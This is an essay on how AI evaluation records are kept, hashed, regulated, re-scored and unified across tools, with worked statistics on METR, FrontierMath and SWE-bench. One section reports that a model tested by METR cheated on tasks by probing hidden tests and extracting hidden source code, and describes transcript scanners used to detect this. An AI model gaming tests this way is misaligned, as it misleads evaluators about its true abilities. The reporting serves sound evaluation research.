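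Laboratories that publish items can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for in their training data. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on a file that contains the string. Every published transcript should include the string, as should the original list of questions, because a transcript is just as likely to end up in a training set.

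### Logs that contain only hashes

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to draft hazard analyses of systems such as emergency brakes and infusion pumps. Its log would also suit an evaluation harness. For every call to a model, the tool appends a line to a file with the time, model, temperature, seed, text lengths, token counts, delay, any error, and the SHA-256 hashes of the prompt and response. It stores the full text only if the user adds the option `--audit-full-text`.

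Because a hosted model may answer differently each time, Tetteh and colleagues don't promise identical outputs, though they do pass the seed to the provider. Their log relies instead on a hash trail, which they say proves what the tool sent and received. The hashes alone can't prove this, because the tool computes them itself and they show only what it recorded. Anyone who can write to the file can also replace a line unless a chain, a witness or write-once storage protects it.

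Hashes of prompts are more useful than hashes of responses. An auditor who has the input files and the code can often rebuild a prompt and compare its hash with the one in the log. But the model may never produce the same response again, so a response's hash is of little use once the text is gone. For a safety run, the tester should keep the full text in an encrypted store and let outsiders see only the hashes.

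Even the hashes can leak information. Many refusals use stock sentences, so anyone can hash "I can't help with that" and look for a match. A computer can also recover a hashed phone number by trying every possible number. To prevent this, the tester generates a long random number, called a salt, for each text and hashes the two together. The tester keeps the salt with the text and gives both to people entitled to check it. Text lengths can also leak information, because a very short response to a dangerous request is probably a refusal.

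Salted hashes also help when a laboratory wants to keep every record but has to delete personal data, as European law sometimes requires. The append-only log holds the hashes, while a separate store holds the texts and salts. To delete a text, the laboratory destroys it and its salt, then adds an entry to the log with the date and the reason. The chain remains valid, and nobody can practically work back from the remaining hash to the person. Readers can also see how many texts were deleted, which would matter if most came from runs with bad results.

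### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed official commitments on keeping evaluation records are in the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

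The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, concerns only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would fall under it. Measure 10.1 commits signatories to keeping a detailed description of their model evaluations, including the results, so that they can give it to the AI Office on request. They must keep this documentation for "at least 10 years after the model has been placed on the market". According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the same measure covers the documentation that the AI Act requires for these models.

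Measure 10.1 mentions descriptions and results but not transcripts. A company could follow its wording by keeping a thorough written account for ten years without storing any outputs, and nobody could then re-analyse the run. Measure 7.3 gives companies a reason to keep at least some outputs. Before release, a company must send the AI Office a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more samples if the Office asks.

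Five samples can easily miss unsafe responses. If 10% of a model's responses are unsafe, the chance that five random samples include at least one unsafe response is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With fifty samples, the chance is over 99%. The Office also can't tell whether the company drew the samples at random. A Merkle log would solve this problem with little extra work. The company would send the root of its item-level data with the report, the Office would then choose the item numbers, and the company would return those items with inclusion proofs.

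The code has a separate retention period for serious incidents, such as a death or a major cyberattack involving a model. Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep the relevant documentation for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the document, whichever is later. If a company releases a model in March 2027 and an incident occurs in June 2034, it has to keep the evaluation documents until March 2037 and the incident documents until June 2039. An old safety transcript could become relevant to the incident long after the company has stopped selling the model. According to the code's introduction, such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident.

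The code also provides for different levels of access. The AI Office gets the full report, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may remove commercially sensitive details from the summary, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards. The published summary will often have too little detail for independent researchers to check a score.

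### The NIST draft

The American guidance, a NIST draft, is even less binding because its practices are intended for voluntary use. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 as AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March. The announcement gives no retention period.

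DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article on the draft, reports that NIST stresses documenting inference settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and recommends canary strings. The article gives 500,000 weighted tokens of input and output as an example of a fixed budget for an agent. These details belong in a manifest, but recording them doesn't protect the manifest from later changes.

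Not all of this official guidance applies to refusal tests such as HarmBench. In July 2026, an international network of government bodies for AI measurement issued its own practices for automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026), which expressly exclude safeguard testing, including automated refusal tests. The document refers readers who test agents to AI 800-2, among other documents. The general advice on record-keeping in NAAIMES (2026) may well suit refusal tests, but developers can ignore it for those tests without departing from the document.

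### Keeping files readable for ten years

A laboratory that wants to honour a ten-year retention period has to plan for changes in its tools. For example, UK AISI provides a command that converts old Inspect logs to the newer, smaller format. The converted file has a different hash even if every message is the same, so an auditor who compared it with the original hash would conclude that somebody had tampered with the file.

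The simplest solution is to keep the original file in write-once storage and use the converted copy for daily work. If that takes too much space, the laboratory can log the conversion as a new entry with the hashes of both files and the version of the conversion program, preferably after an outside witness has compared the two files. Hash functions can also become insecure. If researchers find weaknesses in SHA-256, the laboratory should rehash the whole archive with a stronger function and have witnesses sign the new root before anyone can exploit those weaknesses. A new hash made after that point can't show that the files were still genuine.

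## Re-scoring and re-analysing stored runs

An archive that stays readable for years lets analysts correct an old score even after the developer has withdrawn the model. They can apply a better judge to the stored outputs, drop faulty items or fit a different statistical model, but they cannot find out how the withdrawn model would have answered a different prompt.

| Change | Possible from stored outputs? | What the record must contain |
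|---|---|---|
| New judge or judge prompt | Yes | Every input and full output |
| New rule for excluding items | Yes | The errors and status of each item |
| New statistical model | Yes | The score of every attempt |
| Removal of faulty items | Yes | Identifiers that match the list of faulty items |
| Corrected answer key | Yes | The answers as the model submitted them |
| Lower token or turn limit | Roughly | The point at which each attempt finished |
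| Higher limit | Not for attempts that hit the old limit | New runs |
| New prompt, corrected question or other scaffold | No | New runs |

In January 2026, a correction to FrontierMath required both stored outputs and new runs. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest level is called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that two Tier 4 problems were faulty. For one, the grading program was wrong, so Epoch AI re-graded the stored answers. For the other, the problem statement was wrong. Because the stored answers addressed the wrong question, Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro deserved credit for both problems, which together are worth about 4 percentage points on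 a private set of 48 problems.

Raising a token limit also takes new runs. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens, and reran a selection of recent models. An analyst can estimate a model's score under a lower limit by counting only the answers it submitted before reaching that limit. But this estimate is probably too low, because the FrontierMath prompt tells the model its limit, and a model with a lower one might have submitted its answer sooner.

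Exclusion rules are the easiest scoring rules to change after a run. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, three of the 48 problems failed with provider errors after at least ten retries. Epoch AI counted them as wrong, which gave a score of 9 out of 48, or 19%. Excluding them gives 9 out of 45, or 20%. Any reader can calculate this because Epoch AI published the number of failures beside the score.

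### The procedure

A re-analysis needs almost as much record-keeping as a run.

1. Freeze the inputs. List the logs to be used, with their hashes, before computing any new score, and give a reason for each run left out.
2. Version the analysis code. Commit the program, its settings and any judge prompt. Then apply the old method to the frozen inputs. If this does not give the published score, find out why before going further.
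3. Write the new scores as a new layer, in a separate file with one row per output. Each row holds the output's identifier, the new score and the version of the scorer. The old scores stay where they are.
4. Report the old and new results together, with the number of items that changed in each direction.

Inspect's `inspect score` command applies a new scorer to an existing log without calling the tested model again. The edit histories described earlier are meant for correcting single verdicts. When every score changes, a separate layer of scores is easier to compare or discard.

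### A second judge on the same outputs

In the study of safety in Bengali, the second judge lowered the measured rate of successful attacks by 3.6 points, to 50.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so most conclusions about which model was safer still hold, but the second judge's scores don't support the conclusion that attacks succeeded more than half the time.

The fall is a net change of about 570 verdicts out of 15,822. The judges may have disagreed on many more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. An invented example with 200 responses shows why the fourth step of the procedure matters.

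| | New judge: unsafe | New judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge: unsafe | 12 | 8 |
| Old judge: safe | 12 | 168 |

The old and new judges disagree on 20 responses, as many as the old judge marked unsafe in total, even though the unsafe-response rate rises only from 10% to 12%. A person should read those 20 first, then a sample of the responses on which the judges agree, because both judges can make the same mistake.

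Laboratories will also have to replace judges that providers retire. If a laboratory scores new models with a new judge and keeps the old judge's scores for old models, a change of judge can look like a change in safety. The laboratory can avoid this by re-scoring the old models' stored outputs with the new judge.

### METR's regularization mistake

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, reports a time horizon for each model: the length of task, in human experts' working time, that it predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and the raw data. The suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results:

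p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The program should choose the h and β that make the recorded passes and fails most probable, but until 3 March 2026 it also applied a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians use this kind of penalty, called regularization, to prevent extreme fits. This one made all the curves slightly too shallow.

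A shallow curve can exaggerate a strong model's horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to show where it starts to fail. The curve through this point falls to 50% at 4 hours with β = 1, but at 5.7 hours with β = 0.8. METR (2026) reported that month that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. METR calls the penalty a mistake, so removing it corrected an error rather than changing the assumptions.

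The repair did not require running any model again. It changed one constant in the program, which sets the weight of the data against the penalty, from 10 to 100,000. Someone who had saved the raw data and a description of the method, but not the exact code, could easily have missed the difference.

METR also tried other defensible analyses of the same attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of analysis. It had the longest horizon at the time, so it was closest to the upper end of the task suite.

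| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the repair | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The horizon falls on private tasks almost entirely because they leave out a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The adjustment for task length is more speculative. METR added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no error.

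In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks force the curve to be shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply. METR says that most reasonable alternative analyses give estimates within its wide confidence intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Re-analysis can't reduce that uncertainty much, since the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

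### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, one scoring decision made a far larger difference. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

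| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solved the task as intended, though it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried to do them honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model got the result by any means. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating works only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on those it could not. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving them out removes attempts that would have failed and makes the estimated horizon too long. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

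Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one task, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizons under these three rules differ by a factor of more than 20 because the curve extrapolates such differences far beyond the tasks in the suite. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable and does not treat any of the three horizons as a robust measurement.

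The stored attempts cannot show what Sol would have done if cheating had been impossible. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the model again. METR believes the wording of the tasks and of the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and testing this would also require new runs.

### Scanning transcripts

All three estimates depend on finding the cheating first. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

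Inspect Scout, an open-source companion to Inspect, automates the first part of such work. The user supplies transcripts and one or more scanners. A scanner is either a search for a text pattern or a question that a language model answers about each transcript, such as whether the agent looked for the hidden tests. The scan returns a table with an answer, an explanation and references to the relevant messages for each transcript. To measure the scanner's errors, the user can compare its answers with human labels for the same transcripts.

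Docent, a tool from the non-profit lab Transluce, also takes agent transcripts as input. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and a language model looks for it in each transcript. Docent returns the matches with links to the passages that support them, and can group similar matches. This helps when an analyst suspects that something went wrong but does not yet know what to search for. The analyst can quickly find false alarms by reading the linked passages.

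Finding the cases a scanner missed is harder, because somebody has to read transcripts it did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 60 of 1,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm cheating in 45. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 75%. The reviewers then read a random 200 of the other 940 and find two more cases. This suggests the scanner missed about nine cases in all and found 45 of about 54. Two cases are little evidence, so the 95% range for the number missed runs from 2 to about 30. METR's process checks flagged runs carefully, but any cheating that nobody flagged still counts as success, even in the 11.3-hour estimate.

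A scanner is a kind of judge, so the record of the re-analysis should include the scanner's model, prompt and version. Its answers should be stored as another layer alongside the scores.

### Faulty items

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model has to repair real software, and the model passes a task if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

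| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests need a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
| Tests check things nobody asked for | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, and the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the apparent plateau in ability may have been partly a limit of the test.

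With item-level data, anyone could recalculate old scores without the 82 faulty tasks. The effect would vary between models, even some with the same average score. Suppose two models each passed 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. If one passed none of the faulty tasks, its corrected score is 400 / 418, or 95.7%. If the other passed 31 of them, its corrected score is 369 / 418, or 88.3%. The number 31 is realistic, because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible.

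If the laboratories also stored the models' code, analysts could repair many of the tasks instead of dropping them. They could delete the tests for the two bugs missing from the description and run the remaining tests on the old solutions. Adding those bugs to the description would work just as well for future runs, but the old solutions would then answer a different task.

OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed. Such an audit readily finds tests that reject correct code but tends to miss tests that accept wrong code. Removing only the faults it found may therefore make the corrected scores too high.

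Re-scoring can't fix the other problem OpenAI found, which was that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of particular tasks or their solutions. A stored transcript can reveal this problem. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

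OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that one too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

FrontierMath had a similar history. At the original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

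The rankings of models stayed similar, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models. Anyone who compares an old score from the first version with a new one from the second will therefore count some of the effect of the corrections as progress. Item-level data from old runs would allow old scores to be corrected exactly for the 12 removed problems and for those where only the answer or the grading program was wrong. Problems whose statements changed need new runs, as in January.

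In a safety benchmark, the same kinds of fault can make a model look safer than it is. If a tool in an agent task is broken, the agent cannot complete the harmful action, and the scorer may record a safe result. An auditor should therefore check the items that every model passes as carefully as those that many models fail.

### Choosing the rule afterwards

A developer can re-analyse stored runs under many different rules in an afternoon and report the one that gives the best score. Two judges, three ways of treating cheating and two lists of valid items make twelve possible results. Each might be defensible, and a developer could honestly believe that the most favourable one was also the most sensible.

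The usual remedy is to fix the main scoring rule in advance and publish results under the alternatives beside it. METR did this with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its standard method already counted cheating as failure, so nobody could say it had picked the rule to suit this model, and readers could see how much the results depended on the rule. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions because of that review.

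A fixed rule can still turn out to be wrong, as METR's penalty did. The analysts should then change it for every model at once, date the change and keep the old results. If a new rule requires judgment, such as a rule on what counts as cheating, they can write it using transcripts from older models. Reviewers who do not know which model produced each transcript can apply it to transcripts from new models.

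Registering a rule in advance is weaker evidence for a re-analysis than for a run. The developer already has the outputs, so they could try all twelve analyses in private and then register the one with the most favourable result, and no provider's bill would show it. Publishing all twelve results removes most of the advantage of choosing in private, and an outsider with access to the item-level data can check them or run another analysis.

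## Putting records from different tools into one format

An outsider who wants to run one analysis on results from several laboratories must first convert the records to the same format. Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness all store prompts, settings and scores, but divide them among files differently.

| | Inspect | HELM | lm-eval-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files for one run | One log | A folder with four required files and one optional file | A results file, plus item files if the user asked for them |
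| Overall score | `results` in the log | `stats.json`, the optional file | The results file, under names such as `exact_match,none` |
| Item outputs | `samples` in the log | `scenario_state.json` | The item files |
| Item scores | `samples` in the log | `per_instance_stats.json` | The item files |

Two tools can use the same name for different quantities, so renaming the fields would not be enough. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total loss over the text and N is the text's length. A script published with the compression method GPTQ measures length in tokens, while lm-eval-harness measures it in words or bytes. Batzner and colleagues give both versions for each of two models, with the same L for both versions.

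| Model | Perplexity by token | Perplexity by word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Llama-2-7B leads by 5.4 if both figures are by token and by 3.5 if both are by word. Taking one figure from each column gives a meaningless lead of 2.1 or 6.8.

### The Every Eval Ever record

Batzner and colleagues designed their format, Every Eval Ever, with structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser feedback from about 110 more. They gave a setting its own field if some existing tool or paper already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it, and others could be expected to report it in future. Each record describes one run in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The invented run with office tools, whose manifest appeared earlier, would look roughly like this:

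```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "office-harm/example-org_helper-8b/1790000000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1790000000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "example-harness", "version": "1.0"},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-org/helper-8b",
    "inference_engine": {"name": "vllm", "version": "0.11.0"}
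  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "office-harm",
    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": true,
      "score_type": "continuous", "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {"score": 0.125},
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0.7, "max_tokens": 4096}
    }
  }]
}
```

The source block separates results copied from a paper or leaderboard (`documentation`) from results taken directly from a run (`evaluation_run`). It also records whether the model's developer or an independent party did the testing. The model block distinguishes a remote service, which goes under `inference_platform`, from an engine on the tester's own machine. Contributors leave out unknown settings.

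The entry `lower_is_better` is essential for safety results. A score of 0.31 may be good if it is the rate of toxic responses, but it is poor if it is the share of programming problems solved. A script that ranks models across benchmarks without checking this entry could put the model with the most unsafe responses first. The format can also store ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, as numbers with a list of what each number means.

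Each record must include its creation time, but the date of the run is optional. The run date is more useful for a hosted model, which can change without a new name, but requiring it would exclude old results whose date nobody knows. Settings without their own field go into a free-form entry called `additional_details`, where each contributor may name them differently. These settings probably include whether an agent keeps its earlier reasoning between turns, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

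An optional second file holds the item-level data, with one line per item. Each line contains the input, the output or the full list of messages, the score, any error, and the identifier of the main record.

### An Inspect log in the converter

Batzner and colleagues provide a converter for each of the three harnesses. If the testers had run the office test in Inspect, its converter would fill in most of the record, inferring some of it.

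| Entry | First choice | If that is missing or unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the run | Start time in `stats` | Creation time of the log |
| Model | Name in the individual outputs | Name in the header |
| Platform or engine | Inferred from the model's path | Left out |
| Dataset | Its location, if this looks like a Hugging Face repository name | Raw dataset entry, under `additional_details` |
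| Score of an item | Value combined over the item's repeats | The attempt's own score, then a comparison with the reference answer |
| Type of interaction | Agentic, if the messages include tool results | Multi-turn or single-turn, by the number of model messages |

The last rule can distort a safety analysis. An agent that refuses immediately never calls a tool, so the converter will label that attempt single-turn even though the agent had tools. An analyst who selects only the agentic attempts will drop these refusals. In the office run, 37 of 296 judged attempts were unsafe. If 96 of the others were immediate refusals, dropping them would raise the unsafe rate from 12.5% to 18.5% (37 of 200).

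The rule for item scores can hide how consistent a model is. The agent attempted each office task twice, and Inspect normally combines repeats by taking their mean. If one attempt was unsafe and the other safe, both rows may show 0.5. The overall rate stays correct, but nobody can calculate the variation between attempts from those scores.

The converter can also get model names wrong. Names in the format should begin with the developer, but the converter turns `ollama/qwen2.5:0.5b` into `ollama/qwen2.5-0.5b`, which begins with the engine, Ollama, instead of Qwen's developer, Alibaba. The converter's description also does not mention the Git commit or Inspect's `dirty` field, so testers should keep the original log as well as the converted record.

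### Items without a score

The converter for lm-eval-harness takes each item's score from the numeric metrics in the item file. If it finds none, it enters a score of 0 and marks the item as incorrect. In a knowledge test, this treats a missing score as a wrong answer. In a safety test where 1 means unsafe, the two entries contradict each other, because 0 means the response was safe and "incorrect" suggests it failed.

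Suppose a judge marks 20 of 200 responses as unsafe and 170 as safe, and leaves 10 unscored. The unsafe-response rate among the scored responses is 20 / 190, or 10.5%, but the average of the converted scores is 20 / 200, or 10.0%. If the file also marks unsafe responses as incorrect, an analyst who counts incorrect items instead would get 30 / 200, or 15.0%. The problem doesn't affect the overall score in the main record, which the converter copies from the harness's own results, so analysts can detect it by comparing that score with the average of the items.

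Converting HELM logs carries a similar risk. For each item, the converter uses the statistic called exact match if there is one, and otherwise compares the output with the reference answer. A harmful request has no correct answer to match, so for a HELM safety test scored by a judge, analysts should take the item scores from the original files.

*Benchy* (2026) proposes a format for benchmarks built around practical tasks, and this format handles missing scores better. Each item has a status of valid, invalid output or execution error, and the score of a failed item stays empty. Failed items still add 0 to the benchmark's total, but the summary includes the number of failures, so readers can calculate the average without them. In an example with 100 items, 4 of which failed, the benchmark score is 0.86. If the failures count as zero, the average of the 96 valid items is 0.86 × 100 / 96, or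 0.90.

### One model under three names

Even in one format, records for the same model don't match if their sources write its name differently. In Batzner and colleagues' list of the most frequently tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604. Combined, they would have 1,214 and replace GPT-4, which has 1,211, in second place. The store's total of 22,235 models must include duplicates.

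Reuel and colleagues try to correct this in Evaluation Cards, a public website that combines the records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. One of their examples is a model that appears in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Their software tries the following steps in order and stops at the first match:

1. Look for the exact name in a table of known aliases.
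2. Compare the names again in lower case and without spaces or punctuation.
3. Remove an ending from a short list, such as one that marks a compressed copy of a model, and compare again.
4. Keep the name as it is and flag it for a person to check.

The list of endings is short because a longer one could merge different models. Even so, the third step treats a compressed copy and the original as the same model, which is risky if compression has weakened the model's refusals. Dated versions also share one identity, but the date stays in the record, so an analyst can still separate the November 2024 version of GPT-4o from the others.

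Reuel and colleagues sampled 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names and checked the software's output by hand. The software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If errors were independent, all three names would be right for about 66% of evaluation results (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The true share is probably higher, because the sample gave rare names the same weight as common ones, and common names are easier to get right. But the developers had refined their rules on the same collection of names, so accuracy on new sources may be lower.

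A benchmark's name often refers to several things at once, so Evaluation Cards places every score on a path with up to five levels. A score for GPT-5 on "MATH" might have this path:

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Benchmarks with a common subject or origin | MATH |
| Composite | A published collection that includes the benchmark | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
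| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

One HELM record for GPT-4o contains five benchmark scores and their mean, 0.634. The software separates these into six results and marks the mean as a summary, so nobody counts the same evidence twice. In a safety benchmark, each harm category would be a split.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues used the cards to measure how completely people report results. By June 2026, the site covered 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Without repeating any tests, the software checked whether the record for each of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric contained the temperature and maximum number of output tokens. For agent benchmarks, it also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits.

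| What the audit measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting missing | 50,461 combinations | 96.5% |
| Maximum number of tokens missing | 50,461 combinations | 95.6% |
| Temperature missing | 50,461 combinations | 93.9% |
| Plan and limits missing | Combinations from agent benchmarks | 100% |
| Basic settings filled in by developers | 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both sides | 0.0% |
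| Basic settings filled in by third parties | The same 180 pairs | 16.6% |
| Scores from different organisations more than 5% apart | 181 groups of scores on the same metric | 51.9% |

Comparing the 180 pairs is fairer than comparing the whole collection, because developers and independent testers reported on the same models and benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report their settings less well than independent testers. They may be right, but a field can also be empty because whoever copied the score from a paper or leaderboard left out the settings. Copying is common in the store that supplies the audit's results, where 71% of records come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and another 12% from Hugging Face, largely from its public leaderboard. The 0.0% therefore describes only what reached the store, and a developer's own release document may give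 more detail.

Scores diverged in 94 of the 181 groups in which at least two organisations had scored the same metric, so the figure of 51.9% applies to those groups and not to all published scores. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so nobody can check those for disagreement. The 181 groups are probably not typical, since several organisations tend to test the same popular models.

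Evaluation Cards flags a divergence if the gap between the highest and lowest score is more than 5% of the metric's scale, which is 5 points for a percentage. The rule is the same for every benchmark and makes no allowance for sampling error. In the earlier example, half of the 200 prompts never led to an unsafe response and the other half did so 20% of the time. Two correct runs on those prompts would differ by at least 11 responses, and so be flagged, about 6% of the time. On a competition with 30 problems, a difference of two answers is enough to trigger the flag. The rule can also miss important differences in safety. If one laboratory finds 1% unsafe responses and another finds 5%, the 4-point gap would not be flagged, even though the second rate is five times the first.

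Some apparent disagreements may be errors in matching names. In the audit's most striking example, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that merging distinct benchmarks would inflate the number of disagreements, and that splitting one benchmark in two would hide some.

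The audit also found that the median benchmark had only 3 of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). Most of the 28 fields come from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the others 11%. The median therefore mainly reflects how many benchmarks the description software has covered, and is weak evidence of how well their creators documented them.

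### Accepting or rejecting incomplete records

The audit shows why Batzner and colleagues accept records with missing settings. A store that required the basic settings would keep 1,763 of the 50,461 combinations, none of them from agent benchmarks.

If a record lacks a temperature or token limit, users don't have enough information to repeat the run or to tell whether a gap between two models is due to the models or to the settings. Analysts who keep only the complete records may end up with an unusual sample, since among the 180 pairs, almost all the complete ones would come from third parties.

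Strict systems make more work for the tester. Verma's proposed checks would fail a run with an empty required field. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing companies' AI systems, is stricter and hashes the whole plan of a run, including the tasks, the exact requests and the system's configuration. Testers can add results to a run only if the new plan has the same hash. Any difference, even one the tester thinks irrelevant, means a new run, and nobody can replace a single task in a finished run. This prevents a tester from mixing results produced under different recorded settings. However, correcting one line of the configuration could mean paying for the whole test again, and the hash would not change if a provider quietly altered its model.

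A complete record may also be wrong. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) proposes a detailed manifest for agent results, which the harness would write automatically with almost no overhead per result. The manifest's validator checks each entry's type but not whether its value is plausible, so a record would pass even if the tester did not know the temperature and entered 0.

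For a public collection of existing results, accepting incomplete records seems better than rejecting them, because analysts can filter them out later but can't recover results that were never stored. This only works if gaps remain visible, so the converter's practice of entering 0 for a missing score is worse than leaving the field empty. Evaluation Cards lists the missing settings beside each result and gives no grades. Reuel and colleagues still worry that developers will present a complete record as proof of a good evaluation.

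A regulator who wants to repeat a developer's recent test loses little by rejecting an incomplete record, because the developer can still supply the missing settings.

### OpenEval and current adoption

OpenEval, a public repository of item-level results, organises its data by item instead of by run. Each entry contains one test item and the responses of every model that received it, with the models' settings and scores. The repository holds more than 225,000 items and 8 million responses, an average of about 36 per item. Grouping responses by item makes it easy to find a request that every model answers dangerously, or an item that even the best models fail and that is therefore probably faulty.

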